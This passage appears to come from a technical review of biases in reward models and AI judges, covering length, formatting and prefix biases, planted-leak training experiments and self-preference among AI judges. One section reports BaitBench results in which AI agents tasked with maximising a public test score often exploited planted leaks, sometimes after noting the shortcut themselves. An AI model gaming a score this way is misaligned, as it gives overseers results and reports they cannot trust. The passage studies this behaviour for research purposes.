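The researchers also trained a version that was penalized for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Its accuracy on chat items fell by an average of 7.9 points when the items were changed, from 90.5 to 82.6 per cent, while the accuracy of the model trained without the penalty fell from 93.6 to 78.3. The penalty also helped with kinds of changes that were not used in training. When the researchers used each model to pick the best of 64 responses, a language model acting as judge preferred the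 picks of the model trained with the penalty in most of the comparisons that had a winner.

### Changing the prompt so that another style is right

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what the user wants by keeping the responses the same and changing the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the right one. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

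With this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt can do no better than chance. Each pair of responses appears under two prompts that call for opposite choices, so a fixed ranking is right exactly half the time. A fixed ranking also puts the best of the four responses first for exactly one prompt in four.

| Model | Right on pairs | Picks best of four | Same ranking after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
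| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to score each | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

Zhou and Li tested 24 models, and the table lists the best results for choosing between two responses and for choosing one of four. The leading reward model uses the prompt, but it picks the wrong response about half the time even when the prompt describes what the user wants. The last column shows how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for three phrasings of the same prompt. A high score in that column means little if the model is inaccurate, as in the first row.

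Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the researchers checked a random fifth of the data by hand. So some of the errors may be cases where a user would have been equally happy with another response.

### Removing the question or the solution steps

Deleting part of a trained model's input shows how much its scores depend on that part. Unlike a partial-input baseline, this requires no new training. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this on reward models for mathematics that had been trained on correctness labels rather than preference pairs.

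Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half or all of the solution steps. It also had little effect on which solutions the reward model selected. Without any selection, a language model averaged 64.4 per cent on four sets of problems. When a reward model chose among 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5 per cent with the question visible and 66.1 per cent without it. With the first half of each solution deleted, it was 65.5 per cent.

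Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. But a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, just as a chatbot's answer often implies its prompt. All 16 solutions were also attempts at the same problem, so the reward model didn't need the question to rule out answers to a different problem.

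In another test by Xu and colleagues, however, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did. A good reward model should change its score in this case, because the solution no longer fits the question. They report the size of the changes but not their direction, but the result does show that the models' scores depended on the question when it was present.

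### Adding a sentence about who is speaking

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. They first compared two copies of the same answer with different prefixes. In a case study, a reward model trained on votes from a legal advice forum chose the copy with "I am a woman." over the copy with "I am a man." about 90 per cent of the time, and over the copy without a prefix about 99 per cent of the time. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." about 79 per cent of the time.

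The responses in each pair differ only in the prefix, so any difference in their scores comes from the prefix. But the win rates don't show how large the effect is, because even a tiny difference in score is enough for one response to win.

The researchers also added prefixes to pairs of different answers. Without prefixes, the model scored the better answer higher in 79 per cent of pairs. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse answer lowered this accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am a man." instead lowered it by 3.7. The prefixes therefore outweighed some real differences in quality, but far from all of them.

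Kumar and colleagues found large effects of gender prefixes in all seven types of language model they trained on the legal advice data. They infer that the models learned the bias from the preference data. But the models had already learned from large collections of general text, so the bias could have come from that text instead.

### Finding biases without a list

All these tests start with a feature that someone already suspects. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices. Given a prompt and two responses, the language model suggests something that only the higher-scoring response does, such as explaining a solution step by step.

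A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The researchers train the explainer with DPO on pairs of proposals in which the "chosen" one passed both tests and the "rejected" one did not.

On 300 new response pairs, 48 per cent of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests for one reward model, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25 per cent would pass by chance. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals failed, so a proposal is not reliable until the edits have confirmed it.

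In one example, two responses gave wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The first worked through the problem step by step, arrived at 24 and scored 4.8. The second just stated that v = 4 and scored 2.4. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6 points.

From 50 response pairs, He and colleagues identified six possible biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B:

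- padding
- formal or polished wording
- repeating details from the user's message
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Rewarding a precise statement of uncertainty is a bias only if there is no evidence for the statement. In the researchers' example, the rewritten response states "roughly 80–90% confidence", but nothing in the prompt supports that figure.

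He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected responses and trained the reward model further, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gain required no knowledge of the biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

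### When an edit changes more than one thing

It is hard to make an answer longer without changing its content. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate padding with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples and specifies at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader may find useful. Their example of a vague response also differs in format, since it is a series of labelled points and the specific response is continuous prose. Reward models strongly favoured structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to formatting.

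Double rewriting doesn't solve this problem because it cancels only side effects that occur in both directions, such as corrected spelling. Lengthening a response tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them, so this effect remains in the estimate.

Both adding and removing a behaviour, as He and colleagues do, guards against a different error. If any rewrite by a language model raises the score, for example because the reward model favours text from its own base model, adding the behaviour may appear to help when it does not. In that case, removing the behaviour should fail to lower the score. But a proposal that length raises the score would also pass this check if the extra words contained useful facts.

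He and colleagues also had two language models grade how well the edits preserved everything else, and the average grades were above 9 out of 10. Even so, an edit could change more than the intended feature. In one example from the paper, the editor was supposed to add a question asking what kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. That deletion alone could have raised the score.

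Human choices on the same pairs are the most useful check. If the added facts made the longer answer better, people should tend to choose it too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people mostly chose the shorter version, so the added facts probably don't explain why the reward models favoured the longer one. This difference between people and models is better evidence of a length bias than the models' 60 per cent win rate alone, although weak agreement between raters weakens it.

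Fixed edits, such as adding a prefix or swapping the answer format, have no side effects, but they produce text that people seldom write, so a reward model may respond to the oddness as well as to the feature. Researchers could use both kinds of edit to test for length, comparing a longer natural rewrite with a version that only repeats a sentence from the answer. If only the natural rewrite raises the score, the model is probably rewarding the added content or style rather than length.

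## Training experiments with flawed rewards and planted leaks

Scoring edited responses shows which features a reward model favours, but not where the preference came from or how much a policy will exploit it. To find out, researchers change the training data or the reward, retrain, and compare the result with a run without the change.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

By 2023, several teams had noticed that reinforcement learning made chatbots' answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came with the extra length, using Llama-7B, a small language model, and three datasets with different kinds of labels.

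| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to general questions) | Human raters | 19,600 | 55.7% |
| Stack (answers to technical questions) | Readers' upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% |
| RLCD (replies in conversations) | The instructions given to the model that wrote the replies | 40,000 | 63.1% |

RLCD prompts a language model for good and bad replies, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt, and labels each reply by which kind was requested. Any habit the model shows when prompted to be unhelpful can therefore leak the label.

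For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

They then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training, and the policy switches from short answers to long ones. The average reward rises by 1 but doesn't rise within either bin, so the whole gain came with the increase in length.

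Gains within groups were only 2 per cent of the total on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. When the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT lengths closer together, the shares were 15, 19 and 57 per cent. The Stack answers were already near the length limit before training, so the policy had little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

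Some of the gain that came with length may still reflect extra facts in the longer answers.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows the average length of each policy's answers in tokens and how often they beat the starting model's answers.

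| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. Training on a formula for length worked as well as training on tens of thousands of preferences.

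The last row complicates this result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote just 18 tokens more than the starting model and still beat it, while picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text that did no better than the starting model's. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would seldom write, so the policy became more descriptive. The RLCD results fit this explanation best, since removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64 to 51 per cent.

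The judges were twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models, and Singhal and colleagues caution that these may also have a length bias. If so, both policies may have won partly because their answers were longer, and human judges might have rated them differently. But the annotators must have considered more than length, because the longest of eight answers did not win easily on WebGPT.

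### Balancing the lengths

The researchers also tried to remove the length imbalance from the data. They discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference, then trained new reward models. The correlations in the table are between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
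|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was hardly better than guessing. The original model had learned something besides length, since always picking the longer answer is right only 55.7 per cent of the time. Balancing also left fewer pairs to train on. And if the test pairs were still imbalanced, length would have helped predict the preferred answer, so ignoring it would have lowered the balanced model's accuracy.

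The linear theory of preference learning suggests a further reason. In the two-feature formula, equal average lengths leave scores uncorrelated with length in the training pairs, even if longer answers really are better. Balancing lengths can therefore remove a legitimate relationship along with a spurious one. The correlations on WebGPT and Stack are near zero, as the formula predicts, but the correlation on RLCD is not. RLCD's deliberately unhelpful replies may differ from helpful ones in several ways that correlate with being short, and a reward model can learn those differences even from pairs of equal length.

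Balancing worked well on Stack despite the lower accuracy. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the simulated annotators preferred it to the standard policy 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD they preferred the balanced policy only 44 per cent of the time.

The researchers also added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt was labeled as better than a chosen response to a different prompt. In these pairs, features that usually mark the preferred response mark the losing one, so the reward model has to use the prompt. Accuracy rose slightly on WebGPT and Stack and did not change on RLCD. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, but policies trained on these reward models still wrote longer answers than the starting model.

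Changes to the reinforcement learning step also failed to stop answers from getting longer. Discarding long answers or strengthening the drift penalty made the WebGPT policy's answers much shorter, but they were still longer than the starting model's. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail completely on WebGPT and Stack. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

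To see why length was so dominant, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most differences stayed near zero. The large ones usually favored the longer response, whether or not it was the one labeled as preferred. The model seems to have learned length from a small number of easy pairs and little from the rest. This fits the theory that networks learn simple features first.

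Greater length isn't always the shortcut, however. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and a reward model that the researchers trained on harmlessness labels gave shorter answers higher scores, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and score. Its policy did not become wordier.

### Length in later reward models

Not all later reward models favour long answers, but *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length on RM-Bench for an ordinary reward model trained on the Skywork preference collection. RM-Bench varies length separately from correctness, so correctness cannot explain the correlation, but the extra information in the longer answers could.

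Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones did so less often, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

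One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still had a correlation of 0.27 between score and length on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.61 for the older model. A reward model can penalise wordiness in a controlled test and still give longer answers higher scores on average, presumably because longer answers in ordinary data are often better in other ways.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the same Skywork model to train a policy with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty, and each setting used four separate runs, so the penalty caused the changes.

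Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. But the length penalty could have directly made answers sound more confident, since deleting phrases like "I'm not sure, but" also shortens them. Training on the length penalty without the reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

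The experiments so far used data that was already flawed. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added biased data themselves to see how much it takes to make a reward model favor formatting.

The researchers started with UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings clearly differed, and removed every pair containing the format being studied. They then took responses that used bold text or lists, made copies without the formatting, and added pairs in which the formatted version was marked as chosen. Finally, they tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting.

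| Planted pairs, as a share of the base data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base data contained at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs. The bold and list figures come from separate reward models, and each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

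The planted pairs are an extreme case of target leakage. Zhang and colleagues set the labels by rule, and the formatting predicts them every time. The answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by rewarding the formatting. The base data contain no counterexamples, because the researchers had removed every example with that format. In ordinary data, some well-formatted answers lose, so it would probably take more biased pairs to produce the same preference.

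Zhang and colleagues also conclude that filtering does not fully remove a bias, because bold text won 57.5 per cent of the time even without planted pairs. With 200 test pairs, that rate is only just distinguishable from 50 per cent.

They separately tested filtering as a remedy. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent. A reward model with two outputs, one trained to absorb the effect of formatting and the other to be independent of it, worked better. In the version that covered both bold text and lists, the formatted response won about half the time and safety accuracy was 82.9 per cent.

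### How policies exploited the planted preference

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to select responses and for training. The simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With a reward model trained on planted pairs of both kinds, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without planted pairs, though usually by less.

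The training experiments used a different starting model, one that hardly ever used bold text. In offline DPO, this model generated five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three batches and generated new answers for each batch from the latest policy. The reward model's training data included planted pairs of both kinds. The last row shows a policy that another team trained from the same starting model, using a reward model trained without planted pairs.

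| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

Fresh answers matter because a reward model can only reinforce what the policy writes. If 0.4 per cent of answers contain bold text, about 2 per cent of prompts will have at least one such answer among five. If the share rises to 4.2 per cent, about 19 per cent of prompts will, so the next round of training has many more chances to reward bold text. This calculation assumes the answers are independent, but it shows how a rare feature can spread quickly over a few rounds.

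In the last row of the table, the other team's policy used more bold text than any policy trained on planted pairs, even though it was trained without any. Its reward model had learned from a larger mixture of public preference data, so the two setups are not strictly comparable. But ordinary preference data can evidently have an effect at least as large as the planted flaw, so some of the bold text in the other rows might have appeared without the planted pairs.

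The policies also won more often on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares their answers with a stronger model's and the score corrects for length. Their answers may well have improved in substance while they exploited the formatting bias, but the score doesn't correct for formatting. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version of an answer with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win.

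### Supervised and preference training on spurious examples

Some training methods might resist spurious features better than others. At the data company Scale AI, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three of them:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones.
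- DPO trains it on pairs.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on individual responses labelled good or bad.

The researchers built nine datasets, each in two versions, with 10 and 90 per cent spurious examples. They trained three sizes of Llama model on each version, producing 162 models in all. In some datasets, the chosen response always contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date. In others, the chosen responses covered only a narrow part of the task. For example, every correct answer to a mathematics problem was between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test questions, first with 10 and then with 90 per cent spurious examples.

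| Task and planted flaw | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Mathematics: common words in chosen answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Questions on a document: date in chosen answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document: chosen answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

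Preference training still worked well in mathematics. On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning usually scored higher, but its scores collapsed when most of the chosen responses were "no answer", as expected from a method that trains the model to copy those responses. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, most models had near-zero accuracy in both versions, so those results are not very informative.

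DPO's results may have been stable only because the training hardly changed the models, and a model that learns little from its training data also learns few shortcuts. Average accuracy after DPO was between 77 and 79 per cent on every mathematics dataset and between 28 and 31 per cent on every document dataset, whatever the flaw. Shuieh and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, compared with three passes at 0.00002 for supervised fine-tuning. Scores for the models before training would help show how much DPO changed them.

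The tests also measured only whether answers were correct. A model that had learned to insert a needless date could still answer correctly, so steady accuracy doesn't show that it ignored the planted feature. The common words planted in the mathematics answers included "the" and "in", which most solutions contain anyway.

### Leaks planted for research agents

AI agents now run machine learning experiments, so a leak in the data can also affect the agents' behavior. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted leaks in small prediction tasks and counted how often agents exploited them. The agents built ordinary prediction models rather than reward models, but they were also trying to raise a score that could be misleading.

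Each agent received training data, a public test set and a program that scored its predictions on that set. It was told to get the best public score. The researchers then scored its final solution on a hidden test set that did not contain the leak. A solution that relied on the leak scored well on the public set and badly on the hidden one.

The researchers generated all the data, so they knew the honest ceiling, which is the best score possible without the leak. They used three kinds of task:

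- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, with four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. Of the variation in the target, 40 per cent comes from the features, 40 per cent from a fixed offset for each entity and 20 per cent from noise. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, an honest model's typical error is at best about 0.77. Averaging an entity's four training targets lowers it to about 0.50. The hidden set has new entities, so there is nothing to look up.
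- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. Copying that target gives no error at all, compared with about 0.8 for the best honest model. The hidden set has no such copies.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so the honest ceiling is 50 per cent accuracy. An agent can beat this in public only by luck or by fitting the public labels.

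The first two leaks are contamination, much like having one annotator's pairs on both sides of a split.

Two language models judged whether each final solution was reward hacking, based on the agent's code, its notes and both scores. The table gives the average of their verdicts.

| Agent | Entity overlap | Near-duplicates | No signal | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% | 76% |
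| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 21% |

The overall rate was 57.1 per cent. Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

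These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating. The judges were also told to count solutions with clean code if "ordinary optimization" had produced a public score that did not carry over to the hidden set. A standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would exploit the near-duplicates even if the agent had never noticed them.

The smallest datasets also made the tasks very hard to solve honestly. With 100 rows, the entity task has only 20 entities, so there are essentially only 20 different sets of feature values for estimating 50 coefficients. Across all tasks, the rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, but it did not fall this way for entity overlap.

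Still, in 59 per cent of the 681 runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, the agent's own notes identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Telling agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates or overlapping entities lowered the overall rate of reward hacking only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent.

### From planted flaws to ordinary data

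Planting a flaw is the most direct way to establish cause and effect, which an audit of the dataset cannot do. Zhang and colleagues added a few hundred pairs to the same base data, and the win rate of bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 per cent. Since the base data was unchanged, the added pairs almost certainly caused the rise.

But the researchers choose how common and how strong a planted flaw is. Formatting predicted the label in every one of Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs, while length predicts it in only 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs. Zhang and colleagues showed that 500 biased pairs can be enough, but they did not measure how many datasets contain that many. The 57.1 per cent rate in BaitBench comes from tasks that all contain a trap. In preliminary runs on an existing project for training a small language model, Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating, even after they pressured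 the agents to get good results.

Researchers have to test unaltered models to find out how common a bias is. Zhang and colleagues tested three publicly released reward models, again using pairs that differed only in formatting. The bold version won 98, 95.5 and 77.5 per cent of the time, while the version with emojis won 55, 15 and 28 per cent. All three models favoured bold text, and two penalised emojis. Three models are a small sample, and the test doesn't show where their preference for bold text came from.

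## Labels written by AI judges related to the models they judge

Many preference labels now come from language models because human raters are slow and expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paid $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 responses, and estimates that three human annotators per response would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. GPT-4o supplied the labels for all 270,000 pairs in the Tulu preference mixture, which *RewardBench 2* used to train some of its reward models.

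An AI judge may prefer text that resembles its own, in which case its labels depend partly on which model wrote a response. Suppose GPT-4o compares an answer from a model trained on GPT-4o's outputs with one from a model trained on Gemini's. If GPT-4o picks the first because the phrasing is familiar, a reward model trained on that label can learn to reward the phrasing.

### Measuring preference leakage

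In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that are related to the model that generated another model's training data. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness. The generator and the judge can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. Or both can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other. The table shows one of these comparisons.

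| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges saw the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the difference between the rows. GPT-4o's student had an average win rate of 45.95 per cent across the two judges. GPT-4o gave it a win rate 9.15 points higher, which is 19.9 per cent of that average. The same calculation gives 16.9 per cent for Gemini's student. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4 per cent. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap between the win rates the two judges give a student.

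The score was highest when the generator and the judge were the same model. These figures are averages over two benchmarks, for students based on Mistral-7B:

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

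The score also depended on which two models were compared. The pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6 per cent with one kind of student and 27.9 per cent with the other, while GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1 and 1.7 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 10 and 15 per cent when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, and about zero when paired with Llama.

A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, because two judges with the same preferences would agree about both students even if both judges were wrong. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased. Li and colleagues therefore asked three people to compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to these human choices, Gemini favoured its own student the most and Llama the least.

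In all these tests, the students learned by imitating the large models' text. When the large models instead chose between two responses, and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent. A judge's labels therefore seem to transfer its preferences less strongly than its text does, although the DPO training may also have changed the students less.

### Why judges favour related text

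Judges don't seem able to identify responses from their own student models. When Li and colleagues tested them on whether a response came from their own student, their accuracy was between 30 and 53 per cent, no better than guessing. But a small trained classifier identified which of three student models had written a response 82.4 per cent of the time, so the text does contain traces of its origin.

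The bias fell when another model removed some of these traces by rewriting the responses to neutralise their style. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, but the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent, so style explains at most part of the effect.

Familiarity with the text may explain much of the preference judges show for models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models, none of which judged its own responses, and measured the probability each judge assigned to the text of each response. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Accounting for these probabilities reduced the estimated effect of shared family by 61 per cent. This is only a correlation, since predictable text may also differ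 in other ways.

If judges respond to familiar text without identifying its author, telling them to be impartial should not help much. Li and colleagues tested this instruction and four other strategies with GPT-4 as the judge, on pairs that people had labelled. To calculate what they call error bias, they took the pairs in which people preferred the other model's response and found the share that the judge gave to the related model, then subtracted the share of errors in the opposite direction.

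| Strategy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Have it reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text first | 18.7 |
| Apply one correction to all its choices | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

The last strategy, contextual calibration, worked best. However, according to the paper's appendix, GPT-4 wrote one response in each pair and a student wrote the other. If so, these figures may measure GPT-4's preference for its own text rather than for its students' text.

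### Reward models and their base models

Since a reward model starts out as a language model, it could also favour familiar text. *RewardBench 2* tests this in an appendix, using answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models were based on Tulu, Llama or Qwen. Their raw scores were not comparable, so the paper converts them to ranks for each prompt. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did.

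The eight models were not equally good, and the researchers had no way to match their answers for quality. Comparing how different reward models ranked the same answers avoids much of this problem. If Llama's answers were the best, all the reward models should rank them highly, but that would not explain why the Llama-based reward models ranked them higher than the others did. The comparison doesn't show which ranking was right, though.

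The training data could also have made the reward models lean towards their base model. The Tulu preference mixture includes responses from a Tulu model, and its developers used it to train a later Tulu model. Reward models trained on this mixture ranked Tulu's text higher than reward models trained on the Skywork collection did. The researchers therefore compared reward models trained on the same data and found that the lean remained.

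Choosing an unrelated reward model to avoid this bias can limit how much the policy improves. In the same study, a Tulu policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. A Llama-based reward model with a benchmark score of 72.9 raised this average only to 54.5, while Tulu-based ones with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 raised it to about 60.

### Separating authorship from quality

Authorship is not a legitimate basis for a score, because the same text deserves the same score whoever wrote it. But authorship can still predict quality when one model is stronger than another, so a judge that usually picks answers from its own model family may be picking the better answers.

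Awuni and colleagues show that the obvious measure of bias, which compares how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports the others, can be misleading. It gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but the results mostly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi's got 49.7 per cent from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the others. Both judges therefore had a bias of 7.6 points, and biases across the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

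Comparing AI judges with each other cannot reveal errors that they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the response, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A good design therefore also collects human labels on the same pairs. Suppose the home repair company does this for 1,000 pairs, each with one answer from a large model and one from a small model:

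| Who chose | Preferred the large model's answer |
|---|---|
| Plumbers | 60% |
| Unrelated AI judges | 66% |
| AI judge related to the large model | 74% |

The related judge's 74 per cent is 24 points above an even split. The plumbers' choices suggest that 10 of those points reflect better answers. Another 6 come from preferences that the unrelated AI judges share, and the last 8 may come from the judge's relation to the model it favours. To check, the company could add a judge related to the small model. If being related matters, that judge should choose the small model's answers more often than the unrelated judges do.

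Awuni and colleagues did a similar check with two human annotators, who did not know which models had written the responses and agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. On the usable pairs, accounting for the human verdict hardly changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts are only a rough measure of quality.

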